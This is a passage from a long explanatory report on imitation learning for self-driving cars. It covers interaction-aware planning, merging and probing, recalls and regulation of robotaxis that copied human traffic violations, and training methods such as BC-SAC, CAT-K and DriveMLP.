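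*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) proposes a model that takes a rough version of the car's future path and predicts how others will respond to it. Whether such a design has the same flaw depends on how the path enters the network, as the three routes in Trajectron++ show. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that adding the car's action as an input isn't enough to predict how the world would respond to an action that nobody took.

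### Planning around the best outcome

A planner can act as though other drivers will always cooperate, even when its probabilities are accurate. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies models that learn a car's actions and the world's responses as one sequence. Such a model chooses an action by searching for a sequence with a high reward. The search can therefore select a sequence in which other drivers respond conveniently, although the car controls only its own actions.

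In the simplest example, one choice gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The other gives 6 or 4, for an average of 5. A search for the best possible sequence picks the first choice because 10 is the highest possible reward.

Villaflor and colleagues found the same thing in a small driving simulation, where a car followed another that braked hard in half of the trials and sped up in the rest. When they asked one such model for the highest reward in its training data, it crashed every time the car in front braked. Plain behaviour cloning never crashed but made slow progress, with an average reward of 58.0. They then trained separate models of the car's behaviour and the world's responses, and chose the plan with the best worst case. This method also never crashed, and it earned 78.5, almost as much as the best program used to produce the training data. In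 a simulated town with dense traffic, its success rate was slightly higher than cloning's, at 96.3% of drives against 95.3%.

A planner that prepares for the worst case can be too cautious when merging. The worst case is nearly always that the bus keeps coming, so the planner would pull out only if it could still stop in time.

### The car that never finds a gap

Many planners avoid overestimating the car's influence on other drivers by leaving it out. They first predict where everyone else will go, regardless of the car's own plan, and then look for a path through the predicted traffic. In the bus example, such a planner would rely on the 30 buses that are already giving way but miss the 23 or so that would brake only if the car began to move out.

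A self-driving car can get stuck in dense traffic if it predicts that every driver will follow closely and nobody will make room unprompted. Researchers call this the frozen robot problem. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, notes that cars using popular gap-estimation methods can wait indefinitely to merge in crowded traffic. In Isele's densest simulated traffic, the gaps averaged 2.4 metres and the merging car was 4.8 metres long, so it could merge only by getting another driver to drop back.

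*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) tested one planner in simulation with different prediction methods. In 30 lane-change scenarios, the planner's score fell from 89.1 to 84.7 out of 100 when the predictions ignored the car's plan, mainly because the car made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, the same change made almost no difference. The car's influence on others seems to matter a lot in a few situations and very little in the rest, which may explain why developers can ignore it and still get good average scores.

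Assuming that everyone would keep their present speed worked better on the lane changes than using learned predictions that ignored the car's own plan. However, the difference was small, and 30 scenarios are too few to rank the two methods.

Ignoring the car's influence isn't reliably safe either. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that does this. The planner completed only 37.5% of merges into an adjacent lane and still collided in 10% of runs when joining from an on-ramp.

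### Edging out before committing

Human drivers often find out whether someone will yield by moving a little and watching the response. A driver edges toward the next lane, and the car behind either drops back or closes the gap. Researchers call this probing. Its main advantage is that the car can observe how this particular driver responds instead of relying on a figure such as 93% or 53%.

Probing works only if the car can still stop when the other driver doesn't yield. The car may need about two seconds to detect that a bus is braking in response, and at 2 mph it edges out about 1.8 metres in that time. If it has less room than that before it enters the path of the bus, it has to move more slowly or pause partway.

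Isele built these requirements into a planner. It starts with an even estimate of whether each nearby driver will yield, and picks a gap by weighing that estimate against the size of the gap and its distance. After each move, it updates the estimate for the driver behind the gap:

new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × observation

The observation is 1 if the driver appears to be yielding and 0 if not, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the estimate changes. If α were 0.7, for example, two observations of a driver who doesn't yield would lower the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.25, giving the car reason to try another gap.

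The planner also checks what happens if the other driver does the less likely thing, and discards any move that would then end in a collision, however good it looks otherwise. The car may try to merge only if it can slow down and return to its own lane.

In simulation, the car took 14.4 seconds on average to merge when gaps averaged 2.4 metres, 10.9 seconds at 4.8 metres and 4.5 seconds at 9.6 metres. Planning for a second attempt in case the first failed saved 0.8 seconds in the densest traffic. Planning for a third did not save any more time, probably because too much was uncertain by then.

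Isele wrote the rules for the simulated drivers. Some drivers ignored the merging car, some yielded, and some sped up to block it and then stopped trying to block it. Isele expected real drivers to vary more and thought the method needed further work before a real car could use it safely. Errors in detecting other vehicles and delays in the controls would require more caution.

Mustafa and colleagues replaced most of the hand-written estimates with a learned prediction model. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car and groups similar ones together. For a representative path from each group, the model predicts, step by step, several ways the surrounding drivers might respond. The planner uses these predictions to estimate the risk of a collision, combines the best paths, carries out only the first command and then starts again.

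The car tends to test whether another driver will yield because of how it calculates risk, although nothing in this design explicitly rewards it for gathering information. If a path leaves it unclear whether the other driver will yield, the predicted positions spread over a large area and the estimated risk is high. A path that would prompt a clear response narrows the predictions and can lower the estimated risk.

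Every version in the comparison used the same prediction model and the same basic planner. They differed only in how the planner used the predictions. Three versions accounted for the car's own path but lacked part of the full method. For example, one considered only each driver's most likely response.

| | Completed adjacent-lane merges | Collisions from on-ramp | Collisions in left turns | Deadlocks in left turns |
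| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores own influence | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Partial versions | 56–63% | 15–25% | 5–10% | 10–30% |
| Full probing method | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In the on-ramp results, all three versions that only partly accounted for the car's influence on other drivers collided more often than the planner that ignored it, because they were too confident that the approaching driver would yield. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to treat the car as a leader to whom everyone else adapts. The prediction model worked step by step, so the leak that Tang and colleagues found is unlikely to be the main cause.

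Each scenario had only 20 runs, and a method that collides in one run out of eight on average would still have about a 7% chance of finishing all 20 without a collision. The full method's advantage over the worst partial version, which had five on-ramp collisions, is fairly convincing, but its advantage over the version with three could be chance. The merge rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they seem to come from 16 runs, although the paper gives 20.

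The simulated drivers are a larger limitation. Each followed a formula with a setting for how cooperative it was, so their responses were more regular than real people's. They didn't flash their headlights or wave anyone in, and they didn't learn that self-driving cars back down when challenged. The simulation therefore can't show how well the method handles the hidden signs in the bus example, and the prediction model could still have learned from human merges influenced by those signs.

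Distelzweig and colleagues found another way for a planner to become overconfident, even when its predictions take its own plan into account. To save computing time, their system predicts how others would respond to just five basic manoeuvres, then adjusts each manoeuvre without making a new prediction. This relies on drivers responding to what the car is broadly trying to do rather than to its exact path. A penalty keeps the adjusted path close to the original. When the researchers removed the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time from a collision fell by more than six points because the planner was relying on reactions to a manoeuvre the car was no longer making. These tests, too, took place only in simulation.

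### What the Google car expected of the bus

The 2016 car, a Lexus, expected the bus to yield partly because the car was ahead, according to Waymo. In the experiment in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), two people at a time resolved a merge, and a driver with a larger projected lead at the merge point, which takes speed into account, was more likely to go first. When the Lexus started to move, it was in front of the bus, but the much faster bus reached the point of contact first, so the Lexus was behind by that measure.

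The reasoning also resembles the error in the bus example. Drivers who pull out ahead of a bus usually get in, partly because they wait for a bus that is letting them in. An estimate of the chance that a bus will yield, if based on those merges, would be too high for a car that pulls out without any sign that the bus is yielding. The test driver also expected the bus to yield, and may have drawn on the same kind of experience.

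Google's other reason was that the bus didn't have enough room to pass. The lack of room gave the bus driver a reason to slow down only if the driver knew the Lexus was about to move out, so this reason is closer to the problem Tang and colleagues describe.

Both parallels are analogies, because Google never published the design of its prediction model. The model may have used a hand-written rule about which vehicle was in front, without using statistics from recorded merges or taking a future path as an input. Google announced that its cars would expect less yielding from large vehicles, which would make them more cautious whatever the model's design. But the change applies to every bus, so a car would also be slower to accept a gap when a bus driver was holding back to let it in.

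## Human habits that break traffic rules

A car that copies human drivers accurately, steers without drifting and judges gaps well can still drive badly, because the people it copies break traffic rules. They roll through stop signs, keep up with traffic that is over the speed limit and cross a double line to get past a parked truck. A car that imitates them more accurately will do these things more reliably.

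### Three kinds of habit

Many habits are lawful conventions, like keeping close to the curb before a right turn. Others are technical violations that ease traffic. For example, crossing a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck endangers nobody if nothing is coming the other way, and it lets the cars behind move. More serious violations, such as driving through a red light into cross traffic, put people at risk for little or no benefit.

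The same traffic violation can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Rolling slowly through a stop sign does no harm if the junction is empty, but the car could hit a child who steps out from behind a parked van.

Behaviour cloning can't separate lawful habits from unlawful ones, because it learns only how often people took an action in each situation. Keeping right before a turn and rolling through a stop sign are both common, but only the first is lawful. Crossing a double line is rare overall, but nearly everyone may do it when a truck blocks the lane. Recorded outcomes do little to show which habits are dangerous. If one rolling stop in a million ended in a collision (an invented figure), a dataset of 100,000 rolling stops would have about a 90% chance of containing no collisions, and the habit would look perfectly safe.

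### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla deliberately built one of these habits into its cars. In October 2020, it released a function called "rolling stop" to the limited group of owners who were testing Full Self-Driving. Tesla described the function in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The function let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if the owner had switched it on and the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility also had to be good, every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars near the junction. If any of these conditions failed, the car stopped completely.

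Tesla's engineers had specified much of what a careful person checks before rolling through a stop sign, so the function reflected reasons for the habit as well as the habit itself. NHTSA still asked about it, and may have objected to it. The agency met Tesla twice in January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with it. The stated risk was that entering an all-way-stop intersection without stopping may make a collision more likely.

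The conditions also had a weakness because they depended on what the car detected. If the software missed a cyclist, all seven could be met and the car would keep rolling at 2.5 metres per second. A complete stop gives the sensors more time to detect what they missed.

After switching off the function, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software in February 2023. The reasons still included incomplete stops, as well as driving straight on from turn-only lanes and not always obeying speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

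To replace its hand-written rules, Tesla trained a network on its customers' driving. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive (quoted in Greenspun, 2023), the company used only video clips in which the driver had handled the situation well. Human labellers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

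Grading clips removes a lot of bad driving, but passenger ratings have little to do with traffic law. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, prompt ride, and a driver can roll through an empty junction without losing a star. Grading rolling stops by their results also hides their risk, because a labeller who rejects the few that ended in a near miss and accepts the rest leaves only examples that went well.

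Musk demonstrated the learned system in a live video in August 2023. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the system had no line of code telling the car to stop at a stop sign. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said during the drive that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* describes the figure as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at all stop signs, and reports that Musk first put it at 5%.

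A driver who stopped completely nine times out of ten would have about a 0.5% chance of doing so at 50 signs in a row. Elluswamy's figure could therefore describe drivers who hardly ever stop completely or drivers who nearly always do.

Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it, but at one junction the car slowed and crossed the stop line without stopping. Neither account explains how Tesla picked the extra examples. An obvious method would be to give complete stops more weight in training, but some arithmetic shows why that might not be enough.

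Suppose that 0.5% of all recorded stops were complete. Each would have to count 199 times to balance the rolling ones. But people often stop completely because another car is coming, so complete stops would be rarer at empty junctions. If they made up 0.1% of the stops there, then after the same weighting their share would be

0.001 × 199 / (0.001 × 199 + 0.999) ≈ 0.17

A policy trained on this mixture would learn to stop completely at an empty junction about one time in six. It would have learned the human habit of stopping for traffic, although the law requires it to stop for the sign. To teach it to obey the sign, developers would need examples of complete stops at empty junctions, which are the hardest to find in recordings of human driving.

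### Speeding and red lights

Tesla has since asked regulators to accept another common violation, speeding. *Article 39*, the company's case for approval in Europe, describes its network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans" and requests several exemptions from the rules for driver-assistance systems. One would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic.

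To support its case, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the system had exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it, and in 99.9% it drove no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. These figures show that the system copies the speed of traffic, but not that the speed is safe. A car among drivers who were all going 20 mph too fast could get the same results.

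Keeping up with traffic is reasonable to defend on a motorway, where a much slower car forces others to brake or change lanes, but much harder to defend outside a school. A petition that NHTSA received in September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The record lists no crashes, and nobody has established whether the cars were speeding or, if so, why. People speed both on motorways and near schools, so a driving policy that has learned to match them needs some other way to distinguish the two settings.

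Imitation is a poor explanation for some of the most dangerous violations. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving over 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The most common reports were of cars entering junctions on a red light or moving into opposing lanes, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Some cars seem to have stopped at the light, then driven through while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. People rarely stop at a red light and then drive into cross traffic, and the repeated incidents at one junction suggest that the cars misread the signals there.

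### Zoox's lane crossings

A violation that looks human can have a cause other than imitation. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because its vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which Zoox wrote, traces the problem to 26 August, when a robotaxi made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of the oncoming traffic lane.

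Zoox searched its driving data for similar cases and had found 62 unnecessary crossings by 5 December. It fixed some of the causes with an update on 7 November and others with a second update, which all vehicles in use on public roads had received by 19 December. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including some test cars with drivers. None of the crossings led to a collision, though Zoox acknowledged that an oncoming driver might not notice or react to a stopped robotaxi.

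According to TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (2025), a Zoox spokesperson said that the company's robotaxis might stop in a crosswalk to avoid blocking a junction at a red light, or start a turn late and swing wide. The spokesperson said these manoeuvres, "while common for human drivers", did not meet the company's standards.

In its filing, Zoox attributes the errors to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. It does not blame imitation learning. The first cause is an error in recognising what is on the road. If the software labels a car in a queue as double-parked, for example, the planner may try to go around it and end up in the opposing lane. A sudden change of route could produce a late, wide turn even without a human example to copy.

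The attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic come closest to a human habit, since people also creep forward to clear a junction. Even here, Zoox faults how the vehicles carried out the move rather than its purpose. A person who swings wide in a turn usually keeps going and soon leaves the opposing lane, but the robotaxi stopped in that lane, and Zoox considered this dangerous.

The remark about human drivers also doesn't show that the robotaxis crossed lines as often as people do. The 62 cases come to about four a week across the fleet, but the filing includes neither the distance driven nor a figure for human drivers.

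### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo, by contrast, tried to make its cars drive more like people. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, where traffic is heavy, and said that overly passive cars become disruptive.

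Ludwick's example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. A driver should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a person stuck behind the truck would cross the line to go around it. Waymo's cars now do the same. Ludwick did not explain how Waymo taught them this, so the company may have used hand-written rules, different demonstrations or something else.

Passengers had reason to want the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Jeffries now finds that the cars get through downtown San Francisco at least as well as an Uber driver. Marc Schreiber preferred the older style, having seen a Waymo begin to accelerate as soon as Schreiber had walked past its front. Bindley also describes a Waymo that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next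 to it, without waiting its turn, and then changed lanes without signalling.

The evidence that Waymos make rolling stops is thin. A San Francisco resident, Cossette Drossler, told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo slowing at a junction without quite stopping. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

In September 2025, a Waymo made a U-turn in front of two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, at a junction with a sign forbidding it. The officers had just been talking about how Waymos had started to drive more like people. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo operator apologised through its speaker. The car may have been copying a human habit, but it would have made the same turn if it had failed to register the sign.

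### What regulators did

Officers in San Bruno could not ticket a self-driving car because it had no human driver, according to the police department (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). California wrote its rules on moving violations for people, and a citation counted against the driver's licence (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026).

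Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car had put someone in danger. The DMV then reviews the incident. If the company can't correct the problem or the car keeps breaking the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

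On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymos had entered a closed construction area on one freeway, and that another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV's stated grounds did not include rolling stops, U-turns or double lines.

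The incident with the patrol cars has something in common with passing a delivery truck. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, officers had slowed and stopped traffic so that others could clear debris from the road. The Waymo came up to the stationary line and tried to go around it, edging toward an opening until a patrol car closed the gap. Going around stationary vehicles is useful on a city street, but here officers had stopped them so that the road could be cleared. Potter found no report of a citation, and Waymo has not said whether its more assertive driving played any part.

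Parking rules already applied to driverless cars, and they show the limits of fines. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July. Waymo's service grew quickly over the same period, so the cars may not have parked any worse. The fines since January 2025 come to nearly $1 million, or about $120 a ticket, which a large company can afford as a running cost, but it can't treat the loss of a permit that way.

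### Custom or law

Developers whose cars follow human custom argue that other people find familiar behaviour easier to predict, and that an overly cautious car gets in everyone's way and may even contribute to crashes. Their critics can reply that a person who bends a rule also watches for cases where doing so is unsafe, and is responsible for the result. Drossler rolls through stop signs herself and doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stops completely on a quiet street, but she adds, "I only do it if it's safe," and she does not entirely trust the car to make that judgement.

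A self-driving car gains little by copying the human habit of rolling through stop signs. Stopping won't surprise anyone much, even though the driver behind may expect the car to roll, and it helps others at the junction work out whose turn it is. The delay is also small. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph to a standstill at 2 metres per second squared, and pulls away at the same rate, takes 2.5 seconds to cover about 3 metres. Rolling over the same distance at a steady 5.6 mph takes 1.25 seconds, so a complete stop adds 1.25 seconds, plus however long the car stands still.

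Rolling through a stop sign saves only a second or so, and doing it safely depends on the car correctly detecting that nobody is there. People can be wrong about this too, and those who roll through from habit may hardly look. Tesla's seven conditions for a rolling stop were probably stricter than many drivers' own. But the time saved isn't worth the added risk, because a car that can reliably stop doesn't need to assess the junction correctly before it gets there.

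Who is legally responsible for a rolling stop depends on the car. NHTSA considers the driver of a Tesla fully responsible for obeying traffic law while the software drives. The 2020 version of the software made rolling stops only if the owner had turned the feature on. If a learned policy instead rolls through a stop sign because most people do, the driver may get a ticket for something they didn't expect the car to do.

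Passing the delivery truck is harder to rule out, because predictability and traffic flow both favour it. Waiting can take minutes and holds up every car behind. Oncoming drivers can see the truck and may well expect someone to come around it. Drivers stuck behind a waiting robotaxi are also likely to pass both vehicles, which keeps them in the opposing lane for longer.

The manoeuvre also leaves far less room for error than a rolling stop. Suppose the robotaxi needs 25 metres to pull out, pass the truck and return, and drives at 5 metres per second (11 mph). It spends 5 seconds in the opposing lane, during which an oncoming car at 25 mph covers 56 metres. The robotaxi therefore needs a clear view of about 80 metres before it moves, and the truck may block part of that view. A person can edge out to look, and can often tell from the empty driver's seat or open back doors that the truck won't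 be leaving soon.

The car also has to recognise when it must not pass. Zoox's vehicles crossed lines partly because the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles. CBS News notes that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after its robotaxis passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. A stopped school bus blocks a lane much as a truck does, but children may be crossing in front of it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a later case in which a robotaxi stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind cross traffic and then moved forward into a collision. A person would normally remember that the officer was still there.

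Robotaxis are in some ways easier to hold accountable than human drivers. Most drivers who cross a double line are never stopped by the police, whereas a robotaxi company has records of every crossing and can correct all its cars with one update. The DMV can also take a whole fleet off the road, which is a stronger penalty than a ticket. But accountability also requires a company to explain particular cases, and Ludwick would not comment to Bindley on specific incidents of rule-breaking.

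Lawmakers could settle the conflict Ludwick describes by allowing cars to cross the line to get around a blocked lane under stated conditions, such as a minimum clear view. Police and developers could then check against the same rule. A robotaxi would not have to break the law to avoid obstructing traffic, though it would still have to tell a delivery truck from a school bus.

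## Adding rewards, simulation and fixed limits to imitation

Developers can use rewards, simulation and fixed limits to make up for what imitation leaves out. A reward assigns a score to an outcome such as hitting a curb, so the policy can learn to avoid that outcome even though it never appears in the recorded driving. Simulation exposes the policy to the results of its own steering before it drives a real car. Engineers can also write fixed limits that block unsafe paths, whatever the policy has learned. By 2018, ChauffeurNet had added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, but its network did not drive during training.

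### BC-SAC

Waymo's researchers took the next step in 2022. Lu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate people and to earn rewards while it drove in simulation, and called the method BC-SAC. Training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

E [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E [ log π(a | s) ]

The first part is the reward the policy collects when it drives. R is the reward at one step, t counts the steps, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The study sets γ to 0.92, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for 43% of an immediate one. The second part is the behaviour-cloning objective, averaged over human demonstrations. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much imitation matters.

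SAC stands for soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One network chooses the actions, and a second estimates how much reward will follow each one, so the first can learn from consequences that arrive later. Both parts of the sum guide the policy where human demonstrations are plentiful, but mainly the reward guides it when the car has drifted somewhere few people drive. BC-SAC therefore addresses accumulated error. It also supplies one of the missing reasons, because the policy learns that keeping a margin matters, as well as how wide people's margins were.

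To find hard cases in their 100,000 miles of recordings, Lu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the same ten seconds. They used this model to pick out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a further set of recordings. Every method did best on the hardest cases, or close to it, when it trained on the hardest 10%, which gave these results:

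| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all driving | Progress compared with the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

A failure is a ten-second drive with at least one collision or departure from the road. MGAIL, a closed-loop imitation method, lets the policy drive in simulation and trains it to be hard to tell apart from a human. The paper's headline result is that BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest scenarios. BC-SAC had 55% fewer failures than behaviour cloning.

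Across all driving, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than BC-SAC. BC-SAC also drove less far, which gives a car fewer chances to hit anything. In a further test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without many more failures, while a large one made the driving less safe.

The other vehicles in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures from each of the two best methods, BC-SAC and closed-loop imitation. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of closed-loop imitation's, another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the recorded driver had been. Some of these collisions would not have happened on a real road, where drivers brake. BC-SAC left the road in two failures, compared with eight for closed-loop imitation, but it had seven collisions after moving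 into another lane, while closed-loop imitation had none.

Training in replayed traffic can't correct a policy's false expectation that other drivers will yield. A bus that slowed for the recorded driver slows at the same moment in the replay even if the car stays at the curb, and a bus that kept going will drive straight through a car that pulls out. The policy therefore can't learn how its own move would have changed the bus driver's behaviour. BC-SAC also does little to stop the policy from copying people's traffic violations, because its rewards include no traffic rules and its imitation part copies whatever people did.

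### How a reward pushes the car off the curb

BC-SAC has only two rewards, both of them penalties for getting too close to something. The road-edge reward is

R = −(1 − x), kept between −2 and 0

where x is the car's distance from the edge in metres, with negative values for a car that has gone over it. A car 1 metre or more inside the edge pays nothing. At 0.4 metres it pays 0.6, on the edge it pays 1, and a metre beyond the edge it pays the maximum of 2. The collision reward applies a similar penalty to anything less than a metre from another vehicle.

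This reward discourages the car from staying close to the curb, even when that is customary. Waiting 0.4 metres from the curb lets others pass, but the reward has no term for this. For the policy to keep the habit, the imitation part of training has to counteract the reward.

A simplified model of one moment shows where the two settle. Suppose people keep a distance h from the curb, and the policy's output is a bell curve of width σ. The sum to maximise is then

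−(1 − x) − λ (x − h)² / 2σ²

and it is largest at

x = h + σ² / λ

as long as that is less than 1 metre. With h = 0.4 metres, σ = 0.3 metres and λ = 0.3, the car settles at 0.7 metres. Halving λ moves it out to a full metre, and there the road-edge reward stops pushing. (These values of σ and λ are invented, and the real method weighs whole drives rather than single moments.)

A small λ makes the car wait farther from the curb, where it blocks the traffic that Google's engineers wanted to let through, while a large λ makes it hug the curb as people do, whether or not there is a reason to. Changing λ doesn't give the car any information about the sandbags, which are neither a road edge nor a vehicle.

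The two rewards can also cancel out. Suppose a bus is passing and the car has 1.2 metres of free space to divide between its two sides. If x is the gap to the curb and g is the gap to the bus, both in metres, the total penalty is (1 − x) + (1 − g). Since x + g = 1.2, the total is 0.8 wherever the car is, provided neither gap is more than a metre. With equal weights, the penalty is the same 20 centimetres from the curb as 20 centimetres from the bus, though most drivers would much rather scrape a wheel on the curb than hit the bus. Lu and colleagues got their best results with balanced weights, so in a space this tight, the choice between the two positions depends on the imitation part of the training.

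### Imitation on the policy's own drives

Training a policy in simulation requires a correct action for every position the car reaches. DAgger got these actions from a human expert. An easier method is to use the rest of the recording and treat the action that brings the car back toward the human's path as correct. This needs neither an expert nor a reward, but it teaches the wrong action when the policy makes a different choice from the human. If the human turned left and the policy went straight on, the policy is trained to cut back across the junction.

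In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), most of them at NVIDIA, get around this with a method called CAT-K. At each step of a practice drive, the car carries out whichever of the policy's K most likely actions ends closest to the human's next position. The car makes its own errors but still turns left where the human did. If K is 1, the car always takes the policy's most likely action. If K is the total number of possible actions, the car stays as close to the recording as it can, and the method is nearly the same as behaviour cloning.

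They applied it with K = 3 to a planner already trained by behaviour cloning. Collisions fell from 5.7% of drives to 4.2%, and off-road driving from 0.53% to 0.35%. When the policy followed its most likely action during practice, collisions fell by nearly as much but off-road driving rose to 1.4%, which fits the problem of cutting back. The test had 880 scenarios, so off-road driving fell from about five cases to three. The fall in collisions, from about 50 to 37, is better evidence.

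*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) lets the model drift without steering it toward the recording. The model plans six seconds ahead, drives the first two seconds of the plan, and plans again from wherever it ends up. Training compares each new plan with what the human did in the remaining time.

The title refers to a shortcut that Yadav and colleagues wanted to prevent. If training can adjust the first plan according to how well the second turned out, the model can learn to steer into positions from which the next plan is easy to predict. They found that models trained this way collided least often when replanning at exactly the interval used in training. They therefore blocked the adjustment, so that the model had to make each plan from whatever position it was given.

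When both models replanned every half second, the new training cut collisions by 17 to 35% on three datasets and off-road driving by 10 to 67%, compared with ordinary training. When the models made one six-second plan and kept to it, the two kinds of training performed about the same. On one dataset, the collision rates were also identical for the first second and a half and differed only after that. We would expect this pattern if the method works by reducing accumulated error. It doesn't remove the error, because on all three datasets the improved model still collided more often when it replanned every half second than when it replanned every two seconds.

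### DriveMLP's reward for staying near the human

DriveMLP, which Canevaro and colleagues developed mainly at Mercedes-Benz, uses reinforcement learning to imitate. The policy drives among replayed traffic and earns a reward at each step for being near the place where the human was at that moment:

r = 0.7 × exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 × exp(−|Δv| / 4)

δ is the distance between the car and the human's position, κ is how far the human moved since the previous step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. Dividing by κ makes the reward stricter at low speed. If the human moved 1 metre in the last step, a car half a metre out of place keeps 85% of the position reward. If the human moved only 20 centimetres, it keeps 43%. That suits a slow turn beside a curb. The practice drive ends with a penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the human's speed.

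The shape of this reward also discourages the averaging that harms behaviour cloning. Suppose people pass an obstacle equally often on the left and on the right, and let y be the position reward for driving down the middle. A car that commits to one side earns 1 when the recorded human chose that side and y² when the human chose the other, because it is then twice as far from the human as a car in the middle would be. Its average reward is (1 + y²)/2, which exceeds y whenever y is less than 1. Under squared error, driving down the middle would score better. Committing to a side doesn't help if the obstacle is missing from the policy's input, as with the hidden sandbags.

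Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network in several ways and tested it on nuPlan with other vehicles that reacted to it. The network scored 32.4 out of 100 with behaviour cloning, 78.1 with their version of BC-SAC and 86.5 with the new reward. When they added random errors to the steering and acceleration, DriveMLP stayed above 82, whereas the diffusion planner by Zheng and colleagues fell to nearly 40, even though its training had included artificially displaced starts. This is strong evidence that closed-loop training reduces accumulated error, at least in simulation.

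The method copies traffic violations as closely as behaviour cloning does. When the recorded human rolls through a stop sign at 2.5 metres per second, a car that has stopped completely gets only 54% of the speed reward, and it loses more reward as the human pulls ahead. As with BC-SAC, the traffic is replayed, so other drivers never respond to what DriveMLP does. Its remaining faults, according to Canevaro and colleagues, include overshooting turns, braking late and failing to take gaps.

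### Learning without human drivers

Developers can avoid copying human mistakes by training without human driving data. In self-play, a policy drives every vehicle in a simulation and learns by trial and error from all of them at once. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One network controlled up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight processors.

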